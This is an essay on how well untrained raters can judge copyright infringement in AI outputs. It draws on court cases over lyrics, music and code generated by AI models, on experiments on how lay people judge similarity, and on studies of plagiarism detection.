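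In the United States, a similar dispute led to an agreement instead of a ruling. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in October 2023. In one of their examples, a user asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, and Claude replied with much of Don McLean's "American Pie". In December 2024, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement a few days later. If the publishers report that the safeguards have failed, Anthropic must investigate and state in writing when and how it will address the problem, or that it doesn't intend to.

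Anthropic didn't admit infringement, and Lee didn't decide whether any output infringed, so the stipulation is evidence only of what a company will agree to filter. In March 2025 Lee refused the publishers' separate request for a preliminary ban on using their lyrics in training.

A rater would find the response to the Buddy Holly prompt harder to judge than any response GEMA got from ChatGPT. The user wanted a new song, so a rater who had never heard "American Pie" would have no particular reason to look for an original. The copying would be obvious if the rater could see McLean's lyrics on the same screen.

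### Six melodies and 338 prompts

The same chamber of the Munich court ruled on music on 31 July 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, an American service that generates finished recordings from text prompts, over five songs ("Atemlos" again, "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young") and the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5".

GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a style. For "Forever Young", the style was "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, according to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026).

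Suno argued that the lyrics practically determined the tunes, because syllable count and stress shape rhythm and melody. The court accepted little of this beyond the point that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat. The same words can be sung as a slow ballad or a fast dance track, in any key and to any sequence of notes. Suno did not dispute that its training data included all six works, and the matches were too long and complex to be chance. The judges concluded that the model had memorised the music.

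The judges compared the recordings by playing all of them in the courtroom. The legal standard was what an average music listener would hear. The judges considered themselves average listeners and refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on whether the originals were recognisable. They did study the scores in the expert reports the parties submitted. As EU law requires, they looked for creative elements of the original rather than a similar overall impression.

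Suno's version of "Atemlos" had a nearly identical refrain melody and also reproduced the way the song keeps building after the refrain, which the judges thought unusual for a pop song. Its version of "Daddy Cool" was less close to the original. It simplified the bass riff, changed the string parts and replaced the funk guitar with a keyboard, but the judges still recognised the vocal melody and the way the chorus answers the verse. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls Suno's outputs indistinguishable from the originals, but the judges listed many differences and still found infringement.

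The judges also had to decide which parts of each song copyright protects. Part of the verse of "Rasputin" clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", so that part alone couldn't decide the case. They found that the creativity lay in joining the folk-like verse to a new chorus that turns to a major key, and the output combined them the same way. In "Mambo No. 5", the saxophone riff came from a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado and was generic, so only the vocal part added for Bega's version counted.

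In principle, this case suits lay raters because the legal test is what an ordinary listener would recognise. However, the outputs included the original lyrics, which GEMA had typed in, while the lawsuit covered only the music. Anyone who hears a voice sing the words of "Forever Young" over synthesisers will think of that song, perhaps before noticing the tune. A lay listener might well have reached the court's result because of the lyrics, which the court had to ignore. Testing this properly would require playing listeners the melodies without the words.

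A rater who flagged the mambo output because of its saxophone riff would have picked the right recording but the wrong element, and would also flag other songs that use the same stock riff.

The judgment also covered copying in the United States. A German rule allows a collecting society to bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, and the judges applied it to the copies Suno made there for training. They had to decide whether fair use excused those copies under American law. Suno relied on two 2025 decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which American judges had found the training of language models highly transformative. GEMA replied that Suno's model produced copies that competed with the originals.

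PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court sided with GEMA, holding that a company can't rely on fair use for its training copies if the finished music generator then reproduces those songs. The ruling conflicts less with the American decisions than it first appears to, because the facts differed. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* hadn't alleged that infringing outputs reached users, and in *Kadrey* the experts couldn't get Meta's model to reproduce more than about fifty words of any of the plaintiffs' books. The Munich judges had six recognisable songs before them. American courts don't have to follow the Munich court's reading of fair use.

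The decision is a first-instance ruling, so it may not be final. GEMA can already enforce the bans provisionally if it posts €150,000 in security for each.

### Summaries and a sequel

Most American rulings on text outputs have been on motions to dismiss, early in the case. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether a reasonable jury could find the output substantially similar to the original. A judge who lets the claim continue has not yet decided whether the output infringes.

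Judge Sidney Stein in New York has granted some motions to dismiss claims about model outputs and denied others. In April 2025 he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes the magazine *Mother Jones*, that ChatGPT's summaries of its articles were unlawful abridgments. The summaries were bulleted lists that differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

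In October 2025 Stein held that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's outputs substantially similar to a group of novelists' books, because the outputs reproduced plot, characters and themes. The novelists' examples included a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to another of his books. Stein left the question of fair use for later.

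A month later Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, let a group of news publishers proceed against the AI company Cohere over what they called substitutive summaries. Cohere pointed to the same differences in style and length that had defeated the *Mother Jones* claim. McMahon thought the publishers' examples went well beyond restating facts, since some followed the articles' structure and wording.

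It is hard to guess how lay readers would have judged these outputs. Readers who think of copying as repeating the words would probably clear both Martin's summary and the *Mother Jones* one. Others, who go by whether they recognise the source, might flag both, because a bulleted summary of an article is recognisably about that article. The judges' distinction depends on a point that isn't obvious to non-lawyers. Anyone can report the facts in a news story, but the "facts" in a novel, such as who betrays whom and who is beheaded, are things the author made up, and copyright can cover them as expression.

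Agreeing with both of Stein's rulings wouldn't show that a group of readers can recognise infringement, because Stein decided only that the novelists' claim was plausible, not that the summary infringed. A rater who marked the Martin summary as a definite violation would have gone further than the judge did.

The EU's Court of Justice is about to consider a summary too. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about an answer from Google's chatbot concerning a singer's plan to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to REVERA, a law firm, the user had asked for a summary of the article on this subject from one of the publisher's websites, and the reply was detailed. Mondaq's *CJEU To Rule On AI Chatbots And Copyright In Landmark Case* reports that Google says any similarity is incidental or a hallucination.

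The case concerns a special right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he would consider whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. He would also consider whether the answer only reports the facts or recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the user no longer needs to read the original.

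A lay reader can't tell from an answer whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall. But ordinary readers can judge at least as well as lawyers whether the answer leaves any reason to read the article, provided they have the article and can separate its wording from the news it reports. They need to separate the two because a plain but complete list of the facts might also make the article unnecessary, and Szpunar would allow such a list.

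The opinion doesn't bind the Court, although the Court follows most such opinions. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, Landauro and Foo (2026) expected a judgment within months. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, has urged the judges to be cautious, partly because the case could produce a general infringement test for AI outputs.

### Code without its author's name

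*Doe v. GitHub* is the clearest example of a case in which a close match wasn't enough to win. Several programmers had published code on GitHub under open-source licences that generally required anyone reusing it to keep the author's name and copyright notice. They alleged that Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, sometimes reproduced their code without either.

The Northern District of California's decision in *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc.* (2024) describes a test in which someone gave Copilot the first few lines of a plaintiff's code, including the name of a function. According to the complaint, Copilot's output matched the plaintiff's code except for a few cosmetic differences in word choice.

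The programmers based their claim over this on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act rather than on ordinary infringement. The section prohibits removing "copyright management information" such as an author's name or a licence notice. Money is one likely reason for the choice, since National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* notes that the section allows damages of up to $25,000 per violation.

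Judge Jon Tigar read the section as requiring an identical copy. He dismissed the claim because the developers had not identified any, as Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reports. On appeal, the developers objected that this rule would let a copier escape liability by removing the author's name and changing one word on the page. Even the defendants conceded that the copy didn't have to be literally identical.

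On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected Tigar's rule but still upheld the dismissal. According to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*, the test is whether someone removed copyright management information from a copy of an existing work. A defendant who did so could still be liable even if the copy had minor changes. But the programmers' complaint described Copilot as a system that predicts likely code from statistical patterns. The judges took this to mean that Copilot learns from existing works and writes new ones, which never had an author's name to remove. The result might be different for a search engine that displayed stored copies without their copyright notices.

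This is hard to reconcile with the Munich view that a model can contain a work and reproduce it. If a model outputs someone's function almost word for word, calling the result a new work seems strained. But the two courts were answering different legal questions, and the Ninth Circuit had only the complaint, with no evidence of what Copilot had memorised. It also expressly left open whether Copilot's outputs infringe copyright. The programmers' contract claims are pending in the district court.

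The claim failed even though someone who can't program could see, with the two functions side by side, that they were nearly the same and that one lacked the author's name. Most people would probably conclude that Copilot had copied the code and dropped the credit, which is a fair description of what is on the screen. But comparing the two texts, however carefully, can't show whether a machine deleted the name or never generated it.

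### How claimants found the outputs

In all of these disputes, the claimants or their lawyers chose the outputs that the court saw. They had a strong incentive to pick the most damaging ones, and the Suno judgment describes the selection process in unusual detail.

GEMA sent Suno 3,779 prompts, of which 338 concerned the six works in the case. For each work it entered the same prompt again and again:

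| Work | Identical prompts | Outputs in evidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 1 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 1 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 1 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 1 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 1 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | 1 |

Suno makes two recordings for every prompt, so 176 prompts for "Atemlos" should have produced 352. GEMA submitted the one that showed the infringement most clearly. It said that others infringed too, but Suno disputed this and GEMA didn't submit them to the court. The share of recordings that infringed could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 352 to nearly all.

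Munich Regional Court I reasoned that one sufficiently close output is enough to show memorisation, and that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model towards the original. How often close outputs appeared mattered only for GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, as a streaming service does. The judges rejected that claim because a user who may need 176 attempts can't get the song at a time of their choosing.

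The prompts were selected as well as the outputs, and parties often dispute how typical the prompts were as much as they dispute the outputs. The Copilot example began with the plaintiff's own code, and the Hungarian user named the website that had published the dolphin story. OpenAI told the court that *The New York Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples, though OpenAI, as the defendant, may have exaggerated. GEMA cited forum posts to show that Suno's users commonly paste in existing lyrics, which Suno denied.

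None of this makes the rulings wrong, because a single infringing output can be unlawful however many harmless ones surround it. But the rulings can't show how often models copy, and they probably make the rater's job look easier than it is. The similarity in the two GEMA cases was fairly plain, because GEMA had looked for plain examples. Lawyers often assume that clear disputes settle and only doubtful ones reach a judge, but the doubt in these cases was mostly about the law, such as whether model weights can contain a copy and whether the company or the user is responsible.

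Most outputs in an ordinary queue would copy nothing, though an occasional one would contain a borrowed paragraph or perhaps a few lines of a song inside an essay. Nobody sues over most of these outputs, so they have no verdicts to compare with a rater's answers. To measure how well lay people judge them, researchers would have to sample outputs at random from everyday use and ask copyright lawyers to assess the same ones. They would also need many outputs that look suspicious but are lawful, which claimants have no reason to collect.

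## Experiments on how lay people judge similarity

The closest evidence comes from a small group of experiments in which ordinary people saw or heard two works and judged how similar they were. The works were pictures and songs, not chatbot replies, and participants always had both works available, which people rating AI outputs often don't. Their position was otherwise similar to a rater's. In the picture studies, they were doing short paid jobs online, with brief written instructions and no lawyer to ask.

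People were generally reasonably good at judging which pairs of works were more alike, but much worse at judging whether a pair was alike enough to infringe. Facts about how a work was made also shifted their answers, even when experimenters told them to consider only the works.

### Knowing that it was copied

Balganesh and colleagues recruited 152 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each a dollar for about five minutes' work. Everyone rated the same eight pairs of images for similarity, from 1 to 7. One group read that the maker of the second image had copied the first, while the other read that the maker hadn't known about the first image.

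The group that knew about the copying gave an average rating of 4.61, compared with 4.28 in the other group. The difference is small, but one at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time if knowing about the copying had no effect.

The effect also varied between pairs. For a pair based on *American Gothic*, the two groups' ratings were practically identical (4.83 and 4.84), while for one pair of rugs the rating rose from 3.51 to 4.20. Only two of the eight pairs showed a significant difference individually, and without those two the overall result is borderline. The averages for the eight pairs work out at 4.48 and 4.15, slightly lower than the reported totals, although the gap is the same. Knowing about copying therefore probably raises ratings a little, but not for every pair.

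The researchers chose pairs that were neither nearly identical nor unrelated because they reasoned that disputes over such works are the ones likely to reach court. A nudge can also sway judgments of these pairs the most, since people comparing two identical paragraphs would probably notice the match without being told about copying.

The *Iowa Law Review* published the article but refused, on legal advice, to print the full set of images for fear of infringing copyright. The three law professors who wrote the article "vehemently" disagreed and thought that printing the images would clearly have been fair use.

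The higher ratings have two plausible explanations. People who know that something is a copy may look harder for similarities and so find more of them. Or they may disapprove of copying and, without quite realising it, give the answer that counts against the copier. The first experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers ran another.

### Two months or ten minutes

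In one experiment, 493 people each rated the similarity of one pair of photographs from 1 to 10. All knew that the second photograph was a copy and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier pay damages. The experiment varied one sentence about the original. Some participants read that the photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and others read that it had taken about ten minutes.

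Participants who read about two months of work gave an average similarity rating of 7.21, against 6.71 for those who read about ten minutes. American copyright law gives no extra protection for hard work, and the photographs were the same, so the stated time should have made no difference. Both groups knew about the copying, so closer attention to similarities doesn't explain the gap very well. Balganesh and colleagues think participants were punishing the copier for free-riding on someone else's effort.

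The effect would be larger in practice than the averages suggest. The share of participants who gave the copy a 9 or 10 rose from 20.1% to 28.7%. If a developer treated those scores as violations, one sentence about the photographer's schedule would increase the number of flags on the same photograph by more than 40%.

Other participants read about sales of the original instead. Some read that sales had fallen by over 60% since the copy appeared, and others that sales hadn't changed. This had no effect on their ratings, which is the right result, because market harm matters to fair use and not to whether two photographs look alike. The result doesn't show whether lay people care about market harm, because these participants weren't asked whether the use was fair.

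The experiment had 141 people in the market groups and 352 in the labour groups. After the first results showed no difference on the market question, the researchers dropped it and spent the money on more participants for the labour question. Recruiting more people after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely, so the labour result (reported p = .030) is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the sample sizes in advance.

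### The same picture from a person or an AI

Raters of model outputs usually know that a machine wrote what they are reading. Avery and Schuster, in *AI Artists on the Stand* (2025), tested whether that kind of knowledge matters. Their 397 participants read about an invented painter, Jessica Cassatt, and a large company that wanted advertising images in her style. The company hired a freelance designer in one version and used an AI image generator in the other. Cassatt saw one of the advertisements, believed the company had "ripped off" her work, and sued.

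Both groups saw the same pictures. The researchers used two sets and swapped which picture counted as Cassatt's original, so that the result wouldn't depend on one image. They told participants that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style and asked them to consider only the expression in the original painting.

Participants then rated their agreement with several statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). For the statement that the works were substantially similar, the average was 2.60 when a person had made the new picture and 3.32 when an AI had. The gap was larger for the statements that they would sue in Cassatt's place (2.50 versus 3.36) and that they would find infringement as jurors (2.35 versus 3.20).

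Avery and Schuster repeated the experiment three months later, in October 2023, with 204 new participants and one set of images. They replaced the large company with a small business to check that people weren't simply reacting against big firms. The results were much the same, as the table shows. Its last column gives each gap as a percentage of the scale's full range. This makes the studies easier to compare, but only roughly, because the questions differed.

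| What varied | What participants rated | Average ratings | Gap as share of scale |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Independent creation or copying | Similarity, 1 to 7 | 4.28 and 4.61 | 5.5% |
| Ten minutes or two months of work on the original | Similarity, 1 to 10 | 6.71 and 7.21 | 5.6% |
| Human or AI | Substantial similarity, 0 to 6 | 2.60 and 3.32 | 12.0% |
| Human or AI | Would sue, 0 to 6 | 2.50 and 3.36 | 14.3% |
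| Human or AI | Would find infringement, 0 to 6 | 2.35 and 3.20 | 14.2% |
| Human or AI, repeated | Substantial similarity, 0 to 6 | 2.29 and 2.92 | 10.5% |
| Human or AI, repeated | Would sue, 0 to 6 | 2.09 and 2.92 | 13.8% |
| Human or AI, repeated | Would find infringement, 0 to 6 | 1.95 and 2.77 | 13.7% |

The midpoint of the 0 to 6 scale is 3. In the first run, the AI label moved the average juror from mild disagreement with infringement to very mild agreement. In the second run, the average stayed on the side of no infringement even with the AI label.

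Participants also rated how much the new picture resembled the original, in a separate question without legal language. The averages were 3.81 for the human and 4.10 for the AI, a difference that could be chance, so it isn't clear that participants saw the pictures differently. The bias may therefore enter mostly when people decide whether the resemblance is legally too much. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the resemblance ratings leaned in the same direction as the bias.

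Participants' other answers suggest that they may have judged the AI's picture more harshly to punish free riding. They thought it had taken less effort, was less ethical to make and less fair to use, and was less beautiful and less creative than the identical picture from a person. Participants who knew more about generative AI were no more lenient than the rest. Avery and Schuster suspect that the bias will change as people get used to the technology, and recommend repeating the experiment, since theirs dates from 2023.

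### The same tune with a different band

The picture studies varied what participants were told about a work. *An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement* (2011), by law professor Jamie Lund, instead varied how the music sounded.

A recorded song usually has two copyrights. One covers the composition, including the melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics. The other covers the recording of a particular performance, with its own tempo, key, instruments and style. When the dispute is about the composition, jurors are supposed to ignore the performance. But most can't read a score, so they compare the compositions by listening to recordings.

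Lund took two pairs of songs from real lawsuits and made new versions of them. Some participants heard both songs of a pair in a similar style, with the same tempo, key and instruments. Others heard the same compositions performed differently. All participants judged whether the songs were substantially similar, using a definition adapted from jury instructions.

The first pair was Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and an earlier song called "One of Those Love Songs". According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, 86% of those who heard similar performances found the songs substantially similar, while 85% of those who heard dissimilar performances found that they weren't. The question was about the composition, but most people's answers depended on the performance, which isn't part of the composition.

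The effect was smaller, though still significant, for the second pair, "Feelings" and "Pour Toi". An unsigned project page, *Music Copyright Project*, suggests that these two songs are so nearly identical that the performance has less influence on listeners' judgments. That seems likely, and it fits the idea that bias matters most when songs are moderately similar. But Jotwell points out that the order in which people heard the songs could also explain the difference, and with only two pairs it's impossible to tell.

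A chatbot can change how a text looks, much as a performer can change how a song sounds. It could print the eight lines of the student's pop song as a paragraph of prose, or rename every variable in a copied function and change the spacing. A rater might well miss copying that would be obvious in the original layout. Two unrelated poems might also look alike because both are short and rhyme. Lund's experiment gives reason to worry about these errors, but it tested only music.

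Familiarity with a piece of music also affects whether listeners recognise similarity. Craig and Laroche, who criticise the "reasonable listener" test in Canadian law, draw on work by the psychologist Lucy Pollard-Gott. In a passage quoted on a law blog by Tushnet (2014), they explain that both musicians and non-musicians became better at spotting a theme's structure in variations as they got to know the theme. They conclude that recognising similarity is an acquired skill, so a listener who hears no similarity at first can come to hear it over time.

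A juror who hears two songs repeatedly during a trial may hear a connection that a first-time listener would miss. A rater with two minutes per task is much closer to the first-time listener. But if the same work kept coming up in the queue, the rater might start to flag outputs that had seemed fine earlier.

### Forty songs and forty outcomes

None of these experiments had a right answer to check judgments against. To get one, *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) used 40 real disputes from 1915 to 2018, including the "Down Under" case. Thirty were American, and the rest came from Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, China and Taiwan.

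The 51 participants compared pairs of song excerpts that averaged 25 seconds. Twenty-eight heard the full recordings. The other 23 heard only the melodies, played on a computer piano, and read the lyrics as text. After reading the same jury instructions that Lund used, they rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5 and said whether the second song infringed.

Accuracy in each case was the percentage of the 28 listeners whose answer matched the outcome of the dispute. The average over all the cases was 57.9% for full recordings, 57.5% for melodies and 51.5% for lyrics.

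These figures are worse than they look. The outcome was no infringement in 22 of the 40 cases, so somebody who never listened to anything and answered "no" every time would score 55%. The average listener with the full recording beat that by about one case in forty. (The baseline for lyrics would be slightly different, because six of the cases had no lyrics to compare.)

The abstract gives a much higher figure for the full recordings, a maximum accuracy of 83%, and 75% for the best algorithm. The figure for the recordings is higher largely because it was calculated differently. For the algorithms, Yuan and colleagues gave each pair of songs a similarity score and then looked for the cut-off that best separated infringing cases from non-infringing ones. They don't explain how they calculated the 83%, but it would match 33 correct cases out of 40 if they used the same method on the listeners'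 average ratings.

The better of the two algorithms compares melodies. It puts both in the same key, ignores the rhythm, lines up the notes and counts those that match:

PMI = 100 × ID / ((L₁ + L₂) / 2)

PMI stands for percent melodic identity, ID is the number of matching notes, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two melodies. If one melody has 20 notes and the other 24, and 11 of them match, the PMI is 100 × 11 / 22, or 50%. With a cut-off of 44.6%, the algorithm's result matched the outcome in 30 of the 40 cases, or 75%.

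But that cut-off was the one that worked best on those same cases. With cut-offs from earlier studies, which used some of the same cases, the melody algorithm got only 27 or 28 right. A second algorithm, which compares the general sound of recordings, fell from 27 to 24 in the same way. The listeners' 83% would probably fall too if someone tried their cut-off on new songs. Even without such a drop, the listeners beat the melody algorithm by only three cases, so it's fair to say that people did at least as well as the software, but not clearly better.

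Still, the listeners' ratings helped distinguish infringing cases from non-infringing ones. When one case of each kind was picked at random, the infringing one had the higher similarity rating more than 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This was true for both full recordings and melodies.

The participants set a high bar for infringement and tended to answer "no" to the yes-or-no question, so their verdicts were less accurate than their ratings. This isn't very surprising, since "substantial" could mean anything from "not trivial" to "highly", as Balganesh and colleagues point out. Someone can hear that one pair of songs is closer than another without knowing where a court would draw the line.

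Lay people are fairly good at judging how close two texts are, but asking each rater for a verdict discards that information. This is a good reason for a developer to ask several raters how close the texts are, average the answers, and have a lawyer choose the cut-off.

### Lyrics at the level of chance

People who read only the lyrics did no better than chance at identifying which songs infringed, which sounds alarming for anyone who relies on raters to judge text.

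However, at least 17 of the 40 disputes were mainly about melody. In one, between two Japanese songwriters, the chorus melodies are identical note for note, but hardly any of the words were copied. A participant who read the lyrics and saw no infringement was right about the lyrics, but was marked wrong because of a melody they hadn't heard.

Most of the lyrics were in English, which may have made them harder to judge because almost all the participants were native speakers of Chinese. The participants reported that they knew English, and they could decline to answer if they didn't understand a lyric.

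So the study provides very little evidence about whether a rater could compare the student's eight lines with the published song, which would be a far easier task. It does show that a song's words can't settle a dispute about its music, and the court in the Suno case would readily have accepted that.

### Why court outcomes are a poor answer key

Many of the participants' answers were counted as mistakes because the court's decision depended on facts they couldn't have known. When the songwriter Ronald Selle sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love", the melodies were remarkably similar, but the Bee Gees won because they almost certainly hadn't heard Selle's song. The same thing happened in a case against Andrew Lloyd Webber. A listener who heard the similarity and answered "yes" would have been marked wrong despite judging the music well.

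Listeners to the full recordings rated George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" below 2 out of 5 for similarity to "He's So Fine", although more than half of the notes match. But the judge decided that Harrison had subconsciously copied the earlier song. In another case, two drum patterns were nearly identical but so ordinary that the defendant could easily have come up with the pattern independently.

Some of the outcomes are also doubtful. "Blurred Lines" counts as an infringement of Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" because a jury found that it was and the verdict survived an appeal, but one appeal judge dissented and many musicians and lawyers still think the jury was wrong. The Japanese case with identical melodies ended in a settlement, not a ruling. The Mariah Carey case is listed as a finding of infringement, but in 2004 the appeals court sent it back for trial.

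Yuan and colleagues also warn that decided cases tend to be the difficult ones. An earlier version of their study, which used 17 of the cases, also included pairs of unrelated songs. Participants were almost always right about the unrelated pairs, but only 50% to 60% of the time about the disputed pairs.

With so few copies in an ordinary queue, a rater's overall accuracy could be very high without meaning much. Someone who answered "no" to everything would also have a perfect score on the unrelated pairs. The useful figures would be how many infringing outputs the raters caught and how many non-infringing ones they flagged.

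### From participants to raters

Unlike these participants, a rater can see the prompt. If the prompt is "Give me the full lyrics of this song," the rater expects a copy, much like the participants who read that the second image was copied, and may therefore see more similarity in the reply. The expectation can be wrong, since a model may invent some or all of the words, as ChatGPT did with parts of the German lyrics in the Munich case.

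A prompt could also push the rater the other way. If the user asks for an *original* story about a boy wizard, the rater may assume the model made it up and pay less attention to the resemblance. Two raters who saw different prompts might then give the same story different scores. The experiments suggest that the difference would be modest and would matter mainly for non-literal copying and other middling cases.

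It would be better to show raters the two texts, ask how similar they are, and then reveal the prompt. Hiding the prompt altogether would be a bad solution because raters need it to judge whether the reply was helpful. The prompt also shows what the user wanted the text for, which can matter to a defence.

Bias against AI is harder to avoid, because someone who rates a chatbot's replies knows where they come from. This may not matter when the rater compares two replies, because the reward model learns only from the difference between them, so equal suspicion of both cancels out. It matters more when the rater has to flag a single reply, because a general suspicion of AI would produce too many flags, and the developer might then train the model to refuse lawful quotations.

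Raters may not share this bias, because they see AI outputs all day and may have stopped thinking of them as unfair. But Avery and Schuster found no sign that familiarity with the technology made people more forgiving. A developer could test whether its raters have the bias by slipping a few human-written passages into the queue, labeling some "AI" and leaving the others unlabeled, and comparing how often raters flag each group.

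The larger uncertainty is whether these findings apply to prose and code, since participants judged only pictures, recordings, simple melodies and song lyrics. Raters may well be better at detecting literal copying in prose than the participants were at their tasks, because they can compare two texts word by word, which nobody can do with the feel of a photograph. They can't check for a borrowed plot this way, so the picture and music studies are probably a better guide there. Raters who can't program may not know which similarities in code matter.

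### When the lay reaction is the test

It may be wrong to call any of this error, because in the United States one step of the infringement test is how an ordinary person reacts to the two works. If most listeners hear two songs as the same, the songs may count as the same for that step, even if a musicologist disagrees. The right person to ask would then be a rater without legal training, rather than a lawyer or a musician.

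This is right, but it also means that some of the biases may be part of how the American test works in practice. By the time jurors compare two works for substantial similarity, they have usually heard evidence that the defendant copied, and perhaps how long the original took to make. Raters who know those facts might predict a jury's verdict better than raters who don't.

Judges can be biased too. The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards. According to the law professor Pamela Samuelson, whom Avery and Schuster cite, the court was probably influenced by a sense that the defendant hadn't done enough creative work of its own. The opinion mentioned that the company employed no writers or artists. A court could easily hold a company's use of AI against it in the same way.

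Balganesh and colleagues suggest that the law should either try harder to keep such moral intuitions out of similarity judgments or openly admit that "similarity" partly stands for how wrong the copying was. Under current American law, the comparison is about the works themselves. A reaction that changes when the drums change, or when people learn that a designer was a machine, reflects more than what copyright protects.

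Lieberman, in the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law, sensibly proposes that a court first remove the elements that copyright doesn't protect, and that an ordinary person then decide whether the defendant copied what was left. This division keeps Judge Frank's commercial reason for asking ordinary people.

A developer could copy this arrangement by having a lawyer mark the protected parts of the pop song and raters compare the reply with those parts. The raters would need fairly specific instructions. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its model jury instruction on substantial similarity because a general statement of the test wasn't much help with the variety of works that came up.

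It would also take several raters, because the legal question is how an ordinary audience would respond, and one person's answer is weak evidence of that. The raters also have to come from the right audience. Most American courts now speak loosely of an ordinary or reasonable observer, but some make an exception when a work's audience is very different from the average juror. On that view, a programmer is the natural judge of whether two pieces of software are similar, and a rater who can't read code has no special authority, even at the one step of the legal test that calls for a lay opinion.

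## Recognising copied text and code without the original at hand

A lawyer can mark the protected parts of a song only after somebody has identified the song. This is easy for the student's essay, because everyone knows which song it is about. Most copied passages don't identify their source, so the rater first has to suspect that the model copied them.

Nobody seems to have tested how often feedback raters notice copied text or code when they don't have the original. The nearest evidence comes from teachers, journal editors, and a small panel of programmers and lawyers, and most of these people had advantages that a rater lacks.

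### Being told where to look

In an American trial, the copyright owner points out the alleged similarities before the jury decides. Lee and Moshirnia's 2025 abstract for *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?* describes an experiment to test whether this makes lay people more likely to find two works substantially similar. Lee and Moshirnia expect that it does. If so, they think jurors may represent only a "litigation audience", and that courts should perhaps overrule *Arnstein v. Porter*. They don't appear to have published results.

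The hypothesis is plausible, given how long the "Kookaburra" tune in "Down Under" went unnoticed. If the experiment supports it, raters would probably flag fewer outputs than a jury would, because nobody tells them what to look for.

When a rater doesn't flag an output, it may only mean that the rater doesn't know the song it copies. Lee and Moshirnia note that American courts have treated copying that an average audience wouldn't recognise as too trivial to infringe. A missing flag isn't necessarily the right legal answer under that test, because a jury has both works in front of it, whereas a rater who has never heard the song has nothing to compare the output with.

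### How much teachers and editors miss

A rater is in roughly the same position as a teacher grading essays with Google open. Jocoy and DiBiase (2006), in *Plagiarism by Adult Learners Online*, checked 429 assignments from an online geography course at Penn State. During ordinary grading, the grader looked for signs such as long passages without citations, awkward formatting, dated language and uneven style, then searched Google for the suspicious phrases. Later, the researchers ran the same assignments through Turnitin, which compares essays with web pages and other texts, and inspected the matches themselves. An assignment counted as plagiarised if it contained at least one sentence copied word for word without quotation marks and a citation, or two poorly paraphrased sentences without a citation.

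The grader found plagiarism in about 3% of the assignments, while Turnitin found it in 13%. So the grader missed nearly four in five of the known cases, and both may have missed others. The grader caught heavy copying, such as a whole paragraph. Turnitin also caught single sentences and long phrases.

The Penn State grader's choice of what to search for was probably a bigger problem than Google itself. In Juola's example, a search for the phrase "the dawn of artwork and written language" leads straight to the only page that contains it. Google has even beaten Turnitin in some tests. *What Is Detected?* (Straumsheim, 2015) reported that Turnitin missed as many as a third of the cases that Google found. Susan Schorn, a writing coordinator at the University of Texas at Austin, ran the tests in 2007 and again in 2015, and Turnitin did similarly badly both times, according to Higher Ed Dive. A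 search engine can find a lot of copied text, but somebody has to choose a phrase to search for. The grader searched only for text that already looked wrong, and most of the copied sentences presumably looked fine.

Rawson's *Detecting Plagiarism* advises history teachers to watch for an abrupt shift from bad prose to masterful prose, and for jargon beyond what they expect from the student. These clues work because students write unevenly and teachers know roughly what they can do. A chatbot writes fluently throughout and can use any jargon, so a paragraph copied from a professional journalist won't stand out much.

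Teachers do somewhat better with essays that students have bought. These are usually original, so there is no source to find and the marker has to notice that the student didn't write them. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, seven experienced markers each graded the same 20 psychology assignments, six of them bought, and detected the bought ones 62% of the time. Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019) reported a rate of 48% in another experiment, rising to 59% when markers could use software that compared each assignment with the student's previous work. A whole essay gives a marker far more evidence than one copied sentence, so I wouldn't expect raters to do this well with short passages.

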